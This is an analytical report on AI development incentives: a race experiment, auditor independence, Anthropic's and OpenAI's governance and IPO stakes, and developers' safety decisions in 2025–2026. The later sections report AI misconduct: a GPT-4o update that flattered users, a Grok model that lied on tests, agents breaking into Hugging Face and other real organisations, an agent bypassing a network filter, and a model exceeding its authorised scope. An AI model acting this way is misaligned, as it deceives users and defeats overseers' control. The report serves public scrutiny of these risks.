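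Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran a more controlled study, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each played a company racing against one rival. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development without knowing what the other would choose. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved a player forward one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points in that round. If one player chose Unsafe and the other chose Safe, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player earned 0.6. If both made the same choice, each earned 2 points for Unsafe or 1 point for Safe.

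The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, or half in a tie. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

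The rules allow a calculation of what each pair could expect if both players made the same choice throughout a race of average length, which is nine rounds:

| Maximum risk of a setback | Points each, both always Safe | Points each, both always Unsafe | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

At the highest risk, people chose Unsafe more than half the time, even though two players who always did so could expect to earn about an eighth as much as two who always chose Safe. Choosing Unsafe could be tempting because a single Unsafe choice is enough to win a nine-round race against a rival who always plays Safe. With a maximum risk of 90%, that one choice carries a 10% risk of a setback but raises the expected payoff from 59 points to about 99.

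Before collecting data, Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but people were no more careful at 90%. Willingness to take risks, measured in a separate gambling task, didn't predict who would choose Unsafe either. The researchers added the 10% group later, and its members chose Unsafe more often. However, the groups differed in more than risk, since 69% of this group came from South Africa, compared with 23% and 43% of the other two.

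The paper's positive findings come from analyses the researchers hadn't planned. The clearest is that people tended to copy a reckless rival. Among players who had just chosen Safe and were about level in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. In another of the paper's models, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the game, the ratio is only about 1.3, and the result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

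The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players chose Safe in a round, the one further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed models. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, however, the estimates suggest that those in the lead were slightly more likely to choose it again.

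Every participant had a rival and a prize to win, so the study can't show how people would have behaved without competition. Domingos and Han cite earlier experiments with other kinds of contest, in which people often took more risk when their chance of winning was low or when the winner took nearly everything. Those results more directly support the idea that competition encourages risk, though the effect varied with the contest's rules.

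A setback in this game also hurts only the player who took the risk. In a real AI race, much of the harm would fall on outsiders, which might make people more reckless, or more careful if they don't want to hurt anyone. An experiment with a few pounds at stake also can't establish how executives would behave with billions.

### Who picks and pays the AI auditor

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence sets out four layers of control, according to *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts. A company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. Third-party auditors then assess both the monitoring and the internal checks. An independent committee of the board reads the audit reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

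The summary mentions no public body to appoint the auditors and no common fund to pay them. The companies undertook to set up these controls themselves, so each will presumably hire its own auditor, as the Gujarat plants did under the old rules. It would be better for a board committee to choose the auditor than for managers to do so, because committee members don't run the product launches. But the committee would still spend the company's money and represent its owners.

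The 2025 version of California's AB 1405 would have required people who audit AI systems to register with a state agency and given the public a way to report misconduct. A register makes it possible to exclude a dishonest auditor, but Gujarat already certified its auditors and could disqualify them, and they still misreported 29% of readings. It matters more whether a law lets the developer choose among the registered auditors, and whether an auditor who reports bad results can expect to be hired again.

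A scheme on the Gujarat model could charge every frontier developer a fee, pay auditors from the pooled money and assign them at random. A second team could repeat a sample of the tests, which would in some ways be easier than remeasuring factory smoke because the developer can keep an exact copy of the model. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, which had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year. Few organisations can test a frontier model thoroughly, and some of them may have worked for the developer they are assigned to.

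Someone also has to act on better reports for them to make a difference. In the year before the trial, the Gujarat regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants, so a truthful report of heavy pollution could be very expensive for a plant. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, as Baker Botts note. An honest auditor could tell a board committee that a model is dangerous, and the committee could still decide to release it.

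### How far the findings apply to AI

The Gujarat result probably applies to AI wherever developers choose and pay their evaluators, because an auditor who wants repeat business is under pressure whatever it measures. The effect may be larger or smaller in AI, however. Audits in Gujarat were cheap, little known to the public and widely regarded as a formality. An AI evaluator that approved a model shortly before a disaster could lose its reputation around the world, which gives it a stronger reason to be careful. But a client worth hundreds of billions of dollars can offer an evaluator far more future business than a textile mill could.

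The Gujarat trial also relied on a number that two teams could measure independently and compare with a legal limit. There is no agreed scale for the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon or will evade human control. Evaluators can check whether a model completes a particular task, but they have to judge what the result implies about the danger. This makes deliberate misreporting harder to prove, and paying auditors for accuracy would work only for the parts of an audit that someone else can repeat. Ambiguous evidence also makes self-serving interpretation easier.

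Rare disasters make it difficult to learn from experience. Suppose that hurried AI releases led to serious harm 15% of the time and unhurried ones 5% of the time, as in the corrected drug figures. By a standard statistical calculation, an investigator would need about 140 releases of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The frontier developers haven't released nearly that many major models. If the probability of a catastrophe were one in a thousand, waiting for outcomes would be useless for checking judgement. Investigators therefore have to study the judgements themselves, for example by giving the same test results to evaluators with different employers and comparing their conclusions.

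Such a comparison would have to account for evaluators' beliefs as well as their financial incentives. A factory auditor in Gujarat probably had no strong views about particulates, but many people who evaluate AI entered the field because they fear a catastrophe, and others think those fears are exaggerated. Their funders may have views too. The race experiment received money from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for slower AI development. Paying evaluators from a common fund would remove the need to please a client but wouldn't change these beliefs. If two evaluators with opposing views assessed the same model, after agreeing on which results would change their minds, comparing their verdicts would at least show how much a verdict depends on the evaluator.

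## Who owns and controls the developers, and who can stop a release

An evaluator's warning stops a release only if someone with the power to stop it acts on the warning. Ownership documents show who has that power and what they would lose by using it. The documents can also show in detail who stood to gain from a release, but not whether the prospect of gain changed anyone's decision.

### A duty to balance, and who can enforce it

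Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a public purpose alongside profit. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus filed on 26 October, they must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

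In an ordinary Delaware company, directors who gave up profit to benefit the public would have to argue that shareholders gained in the long run. Anthropic's directors don't need that argument. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reported that the company warns investors it may delay or abandon business opportunities to serve its purpose, even when this hurts the near-term value of their shares. An investor who lost money because of a delay would therefore have little ground for complaint.

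The directors have almost as much freedom to go ahead with a release. Delaware law accepts a balancing decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest, and reached a result that some person of sound judgement could approve. Directors who released a risky model after a proper discussion would usually meet that test. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and in a listed company they must hold the lesser of 2% of the shares or $2 million worth.

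Under the statute, owning shares also doesn't by itself give a director a conflict of interest in these decisions, unless it would in an ordinary company. A founder with $20 billion in shares who must decide whether to delay a model has a conflict in the everyday sense, but a Delaware court probably wouldn't disqualify him. Few public benefit corporations have listed their shares, and those that have are much smaller than Anthropic, as the Los Angeles Times noted, so courts have rarely had to decide what the duty requires.

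### The trust's four seats

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has places for five trustees, who are meant to have no financial stake in the company. The trust owns a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove directors but gives it no claim on profits. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust at first chose one of five directors and was to choose a second and third as time passed or the company raised more money.

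HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust elects three of the board's now seven directors outright, although it is usually said to fill four seats. The trust also nominates a fourth director, who may have the deciding vote, but it can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. Nasdaq normally wants independent directors on such a committee, but Anthropic has used an exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on it, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. She is a co-founder and the chief executive's sister.

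The trust can therefore be sure of choosing only three of the seven directors in a dispute with the founders. If the fourth sides with management, the trust can't replace that director without the committee's agreement. An empty seat may also help management by allowing tied votes. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, reports that the chief executive broke ties under the charter in force in early October 2026, and that one of the trust's four seats was vacant. Anthropic planned to amend the charter for the listing, so the rule on ties may have changed.

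Press accounts disagree about whether the trust can stop a release. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss magazine's version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that it can halt company decisions. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, writes that it can delay or stop a model, but also quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute as saying that neither the trust nor its trustees has authority over day-to-day decisions. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which summarises the final prospectus, describes the trust's role as appointment and advice. NDTV Profit found no power to dismiss the chief executive.

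The prospectus is better evidence than the articles that contradict it. If it is right, the trust can stop a release only indirectly, by electing directors who would stop it or removing directors who won't. Replacing directors takes time, and a launch may be days away. The 2023 design entitled the trustees to advance notice of certain major board actions, but these may not include a model release. The board has its own safety and risk committee, made up of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both hold board seats that the trust fills.

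### How the founders keep control

Anthropic's seven founders own one Class F share through a company called Founder LLC. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors the trust doesn't choose. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) explains that each founder has one vote on how to use the share, so any four can direct the majority, but Dario Amodei can't do so alone. If the company issues more shares, the Class F share's weight adjusts to stay at 50.1%, so the founders could sell most of their stock and still control the vote. Libnanews reports that the arrangement begins to unwind only if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, and that the share then lasts another 450 days.

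Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. According to NPR, dissolving it after the listing requires the approval of all seven founders and a majority of the voting shareholders, so outside investors can no longer remove it over the founders' objections.

Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralise their power in a dispute over whether to delay a model for a couple of months of extra tests. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an independent writer's close reading of the prospectus, reaches the same conclusion. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which vote only on certain limited matters, presumably including the future of the trust.

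A single founder could block Tallarita's scenario by refusing. But the founders might not need to go through with it, since trustees who know that the trust can be abolished may avoid a fight. The trust agreement was not public when loops wrote in October, so the trustees may have protections or weaknesses that outsiders don't know about.

### What a delay would cost the people in charge

Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78. The offering raised $81.3 billion, of which about $79.4 billion went to the company, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported that a private placement raised another $26 billion from seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. At the first day's closing price, the company was worth about $1.3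 trillion, or $1.8 trillion counting stock options and similar claims, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 245 million shares for each founder, including some options. At the closing price of $97.17, each holding was worth more than $23 billion. WGCU reported that the founders sold just over 23 million shares between them in the offering. That is about 1.4% of what they held. Nearly all of their fortune still depends on the share price, and a 10% fall would cost each of them more than $2 billion.

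The founders have promised to give 80% of their equity to philanthropy. If they keep that voluntary promise, the same fall would cost each of them less than $500 million personally, but it would also take nearly $2 billion from the causes each wants to support. Someone who has given up a private fortune for those causes may mind that loss just as much, so the pledge reduces the suspicion of greed more than it reduces the financial incentive.

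Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in equity, NPR reported. That averages about $44 million per employee, though individual holdings must be very unequal. These shareholders include the employees who test models and those who would vote on the trust's future. The trustees' Class T share does not lose value when the company's share price falls, but the trustees have no direct say in whether a model is released.

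### The argument that commercial success supports safety

At the listing, Amodei argued that stronger finances would add to Anthropic's resolve. He also promised "unequivocally" to pace the training and release of its systems, and to take as long as necessary to be confident that they are safe and under human control. The argument about finances has some force, because a company can delay a release only if it has the cash to pay its staff in the meantime.

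Anthropic has enough cash that a delay of a few months wouldn't threaten its survival. Mowshowitz puts its reserves before the listing at $131 billion, and the offering and the private placement added about $105 billion. It spent nearly $9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Even if computing costs rose to $50 billion a year, the money would cover them for more than four years.

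Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, is sceptical. Tangermann quotes her telling *The Verge* that the public can only trust the founders and the trustees to balance society's interests, and that "the real constraint" on any impulse to do so is Anthropic's need for money. Anthropic has enough cash to overcome that constraint for a few months, but not for a decade. Its long-term spending commitments are more than three times its cash, so its revenue has to keep growing. Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses its models to build their successors. If so, it could delay briefly but could not pause for long while competitors carried on.

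Amodei's promise also commits Anthropic to less than it seems to. He told CNBC that AI had given developers who used to drive at 60 miles an hour the ability to drive at 200, and that Anthropic might choose 90, which is still 50% faster than before. The Los Angeles Times cites a report by the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research that found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too, a condition that Amodei left out of his promise at Nasdaq.

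A prospectus is probably a better guide to the company's plans than a speech, because investors can sue over false statements in it. But lawyers draft prospectuses to cover every eventuality, and a company that privately intended to slow down on its own would have good reason not to commit itself.

### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI now has a similar structure, but it began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise capital, and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any excess going to the nonprofit. In October 2025 it abolished the cap and turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors.

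The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, let OpenAI restructure after it accepted conditions. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is stricter than Anthropic's duty to balance the two. The foundation's safety and security committee can halt a release. Its chairman, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the foundation's board but is only an observer on the company's.

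Most of the foundation's other directors also sit on the company's board, so largely the same people supervise the business and run it. Unlike Anthropic's trust, the foundation also has a large financial stake in the company. OpenAI is reportedly seeking funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Paypers, which would make a 26% share worth $325 billion. New investment may since have reduced the foundation's share, but a decision that lowered OpenAI's value would still shrink the foundation's budget for charity.

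OpenAI could also go back to the attorneys general and ask them to ease the terms of the 2025 agreement. A critic of the arrangement told Fortune that if the structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation, he wouldn't be surprised to see OpenAI do this. OpenAI doesn't plan to go public until 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. If it seeks a change shortly before then, that would be strong evidence that investors' money can loosen a safety rule. The legal paper that Fortune described favours Anthropic's structure but concludes that neither company has resolved the tension between mission and money.

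### What the Musk lawsuit revealed about motive

Ownership documents show people's incentives, but their reasons seldom enter the public record. OpenAI is a partial exception because a lawsuit made private papers public. Elon Musk, a co-founder who left in 2018 and later started the competitor xAI, sued OpenAI and its leaders in 2024, alleging that they had abandoned their charitable purpose.

The most striking evidence comes from journal entries that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in 2017. As the founders debated whether to create a for-profit company, Brockman asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. He also worried that it would be a lie to claim commitment to the nonprofit and then convert it a few months later. Because he wrote these entries privately while he was helping to make the decision, they are much better evidence of motive than a later interview.

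Even so, the papers show that he thought about money, but not that it decided the matter. Emails from the same period show that the founders, including Musk, were convinced a nonprofit couldn't raise the billions needed to compete with Google. In 2018 Musk endorsed a proposal to attach OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, which would pay for its research. The founders might have chosen a for-profit structure even if none of them had wanted to be rich. The papers are also about how to organise the company, years before it had a product, so they are only indirect evidence of how anyone there now judges whether a model is safe.

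### Google, Meta and xAI

At Google, Meta and xAI, the safety team works inside an ordinary listed company with no trust or foundation above it. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half of the votes at Google's parent, Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61% at Meta. xAI merged in February 2026 with Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which went public in June. xAI had been a Nevada benefit corporation but gave up that status in 2024 without announcing it.

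Founders with this much voting power can ignore both shareholders who want a faster release and a safety team that wants a slower one. Anthropic's share classes borrow from this model, as Lichtenberg (2026) observed in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The main difference is the trust's three secure seats. Meta's board can advise Zuckerberg to hold back a model, but he can replace directors who insist on it.

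### What share prices can reveal

If investors value cautious companies less, those companies' share prices should be lower. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted in June that Anthropic's duty to the public could lead some investors to value it at a discount. The shares sold above the offering's price range, but nobody knows what investors would have paid for an identical company without that duty.

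Prospective buyers did lower their estimates of the company's value before the listing. According to The Paypers, the estimates fell from as much as $2 trillion in early October to $1.4–1.5 trillion after a company briefing on its finances, then to $1.2–1.3 trillion after the Nasdaq 100 dropped 6.4% on 5 November. Financial results and the general market are enough to explain both declines. The prospectus, which warned of catastrophe, also appeared in late October, but the estimates can't show whether it contributed.

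Amodei's essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown came out in September, when Anthropic had no listed shares, so any investor reaction could appear only in the shares of other companies, such as its chip suppliers. A fall in those shares would suggest that investors expected developers to buy fewer chips, which is little evidence of pressure on Anthropic. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two developers can each be worth more if they slow down together, so the same announcement could be bad for suppliers and good for developers.

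Now that Anthropic has a share price, a future delay will give better evidence, though it will need careful interpretation. Suppose, with invented figures, that the company postpones a model by three months and its shares fall 6% on a day when similar companies fall 2%. The extra 4% of its $1.3 trillion market value is $52 billion, about three times Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The delay could hardly cost that much in sales, so investors would have to be reacting to something else, such as a fear that the model has a serious fault or that a rival will take a lasting lead.

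A lower share price also doesn't force a board to act. In most listed companies, unhappy shareholders can vote the directors out or sell to a buyer who will. Anthropic's public shareholders can do neither, because the founders and the trust together control every board seat. Index funds generally hold a stock whatever the company decides, and they may buy up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of 2026, according to an estimate in Khaleej Times. The investor pressure Tallarita expects would have to work through the founders' own wealth, the morale of employees paid in shares, and the cost of raising more money.

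### When a board used its power

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with its members. The directors had clear legal authority to do so, and the investors had no vote. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman returned as chief executive four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure, and that most of the directors who had removed him left.

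After the board dismissed Altman, nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Many had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale at risk. They also had other reasons to want him back, such as loyalty or anger at a board that barely explained its decision. A later independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and found that concerns about product safety had not prompted it. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what happens when a board stops a dangerous model, but it does show that employees with shares can defeat a board that shareholders can't outvote. Anthropic's employees now have far more money at stake than OpenAI's did then.

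Directors and trustees have rarely used such powers in public since. A trust that never removes a director may be too weak to do so, or managers may drop plans they know it would oppose. Distinguishing between these explanations would require board minutes and abandoned release plans, which the companies don't publish.

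## What developers did when safety and revenue pulled apart

Board minutes are private, but the public can see most releases, some delays and many changes to companies' safety rules. The table lists eleven decisions from 2025 and 2026 in which safety and revenue seemed to conflict. These are prominent cases, not a random sample, so counting them can't show whether developers usually put safety or revenue first.

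| Date | Decision | Likely gain or cost | Pressures in force | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI launches a ChatGPT update that flatters users | Gain: users return more often | Need to justify a high valuation | Users in a trial liked it |
| August 2025 | xAI releases Grok Code Fast 1, which exceeds its own limit on lying | Gain: a coding product on the market | Rival coding tools | The limit didn't apply to a coding model |
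| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex, allegedly without required safeguards | Gain: a lead in coding | Race for coding customers | The model lacks long-range autonomy |
| 12 February 2026 | Google upgrades Deep Think without publishing new risk tests | Gain: an earlier launch | Rival launches | Existing tests still applied |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Gain: freedom to keep training | Fast-moving rivals | One company can't bind itself while others race |
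| Spring 2026 | Anthropic limits Mythos Preview to selected partners | Cost: lost sales | Demand beyond its computing capacity | Risk of misuse in cyberattacks |
| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | Cost: a short delay | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Need for stronger controls |
| August 2026 | Anthropic pauses riskier training environments | Cost: slower training | Its models' break-ins; planned listing | Better alignment and security |
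| September 2026 | Meta discloses that it delayed a Muse model | Cost: later sales | Stronger rivals | Safety and security concerns |
| September 2026 | OpenAI pauses training and tool use for its most capable models | Cost: slower research | New incidents; fundraising | Need for more safeguards |
| September 2026 | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Cost: no October launch | New incidents; rival launches | The model strayed beyond its authorised scope |

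The decisions that favoured release all came before March 2026, and those that favoured caution came later. Developers were earning far more by then, so caution probably meant giving up more revenue. But their models had also become more dangerous, and by the end of July the public knew that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into real organisations during tests. Developers would therefore have had new reasons to be careful whether they cared about safety or only about their own interests.

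### An update that flattered users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind the chatbot. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

OpenAI refines its models through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

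In an invented example, the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while users give them 4 and 9. If user ratings make up 10% of the total, the honest answer wins 7.6 to 5.4. At 50%, the flattering answer wins 7 to 6. Once the ratings count for more than 37.5%, the model starts learning to flatter, even though nobody at the company has asked for it.

OpenAI's tests before launch looked good, though none of them measured flattery. In a small trial that tracked ratings, preferences and usage, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched it because of the users' response, and later described this as "the wrong call". The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night. It began restoring the old version on Monday.

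The Decoder, summarising a *New York Times* investigation, reported that a version known inside OpenAI as "HH" won the trial because people came back to it more often. It also reported that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but that managers approved it to prioritise engagement. OpenAI says the testers never explicitly flagged sycophancy. In both accounts, usage figures outweighed the doubts of people who had talked to the model.

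OpenAI also had a financial reason to care about those figures. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes enormous pressure on the company to justify its valuation and attract the billions it needed for staff and chips. The tests already favoured what brings customers back, so nobody had to mention revenue when deciding on the launch. But user ratings are also a reasonable measure of quality. A charity running a chatbot might have trusted them too, although it would have had less reason to count return visits.

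The withdrawal is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would give up money for safety, because users had already complained loudly, the old version was ready, and keeping the new one might have driven customers away. The company would give up more money by keeping its later promise to block a launch over behaviour problems even when the evidence was qualitative and the trial figures looked good.

### Disputes over the developers' own rules

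The clearest accusations that developers rushed releases in early 2026 came from people who compared those releases with the developers' published rules. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks those rules, alleged that OpenAI had broken its Preparedness Framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software.

In its safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated the model as High risk in cybersecurity, the first it had launched in that category. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's framework then required safeguards against misalignment, which would catch a model deceiving its developers, hiding its abilities or working against their intentions. The group found no sign that OpenAI had put them in place before release.

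According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. The company conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", but said that a model needed these safeguards only if it combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. However, Gallagher points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that OpenAI admits it has no robust way to measure the autonomy whose absence justified the exemption.

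The commercial stakes were high. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, reported on launch day that OpenAI believed it had finally taken the lead in AI coding, one of the industry's most closely watched races. Yet OpenAI rated the model High as a precaution, without having established that it was that capable. A company that cared only about the launch could have rated it lower and avoided the argument.

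The dispute resurfaced in July, when Fortune (2026) reported experts' claims that OpenAI might already have crossed its own red lines because of its rogue models. Those incidents make the missing safeguards look more important, but they don't show that the safeguards would have prevented anything, or that OpenAI's reading of its rules in February was insincere.

Gallagher, writing about the Midas Project's findings, describes two similar cases. xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week after publishing the framework, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance". Its upgraded Deep Think scored 84.6%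 on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, but Google said that Gemini 3 Pro's evaluations still applied. It later said it had run further safety tests, which it hadn't published. A week afterwards it launched Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on that model.

All three companies interpreted their rules in a way that let them release their models. If these were honest mistakes about vague wording, some should have delayed a launch. But a watchdog looks for violations, and a company that reads a rule too strictly has no reason to announce it, so such delays may have happened without being reported. The legal penalty for reading a rule too generously is small. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, with a maximum fine of $1 million per violation.

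### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

A company can avoid breaking a strict rule by replacing it. Under Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, if a model reached a listed capability, the company had to put a matching safeguard in place or pause. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the core commitment. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

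Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". An honest finding of danger could have forced a slowdown that would devastate the business, so the rules gave Anthropic a reason to judge its own models safe.

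Karnofsky said he didn't believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. Because he is an insider, he is more persuasive when he admits the pressure than when he denies its effect. People under such pressure may not notice that it has affected them, as the students in the mock lawsuit did not. His argument still supports changing the rule, because evaluators can be more candid if a bad result has milder consequences, although a bad result then does less to stop the company.

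Kaplan's reason, like the belief Coxon attributed to Anthropic's staff, would make sense even for a developer with no interest in profit. The timing and content of the change fit that reason, but they also suit the commercial interests of a company whose revenue was growing quickly. The two motives would lead to different decisions if Anthropic had a large lead and a model it couldn't make safe. The new policy still allows a pause in that case, though Anthropic would judge its own lead.

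In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted that developers would discard such policies when they became inconvenient, because the investors and computing suppliers who fund training wouldn't tolerate rules that reduced their returns. Their prediction was right, but Kaplan's explanation would have supported the same prediction without any pressure from investors.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, already allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* reports that in the same version OpenAI also became willing to consider releasing "high risk" models and removed mass manipulation from the dangers it assessed before release. Rules that depend on rivals' conduct can weaken safety practices across companies, because each company that relaxes its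 rules gives the others a reason to do the same. Such rules could also support restraint if each company promised to slow down when the others did.

Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic also published a separate document for the law, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Gallagher finds that it is much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy and has no binding safeguards, so the most detailed promises are in the document that the law doesn't enforce. A cautious lawyer would probably have recommended this arrangement whatever the company's motives, because more detail in the enforceable document would create more ways to break the law.

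### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI took its most expensive precautions after its own agents caused harm. From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills broke into the systems of the model distributor Hugging Face. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

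The August pause was short. OpenAI began giving selected customers its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, 16 days after the announcement. OpenAI kept earning money from ChatGPT and its other products throughout, so any sales it lost were due to the slightly later launch.

OpenAI went further after an agent in a training run got past a network filter on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The company stopped that run and then announced that it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

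On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) explains that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI was trying to raise money at the time, and its competitors were releasing new models. Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. The decision suggests that OpenAI doesn't always put its next launch ahead of safety.

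The decision is still compatible with a strong interest in profit. Companies buy agents to work inside their own computer systems, and an agent that ignores its limits could damage a customer's data or attack another business in the customer's name. Tsoy's model predicts that developers will spend heavily to prevent failures that customers notice, such as these. After the Hugging Face incident, another escape could also have brought lawsuits or new regulation. The shelving shows that OpenAI will accept a large immediate cost, but not whether it did so out of concern for the public or for future sales.

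Anthropic's pause also followed an accident. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured evaluations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company said that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments (simulated tasks on which a model practises) for several weeks. Other work could continue, and Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in August or September and another in September or October, according to dates in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

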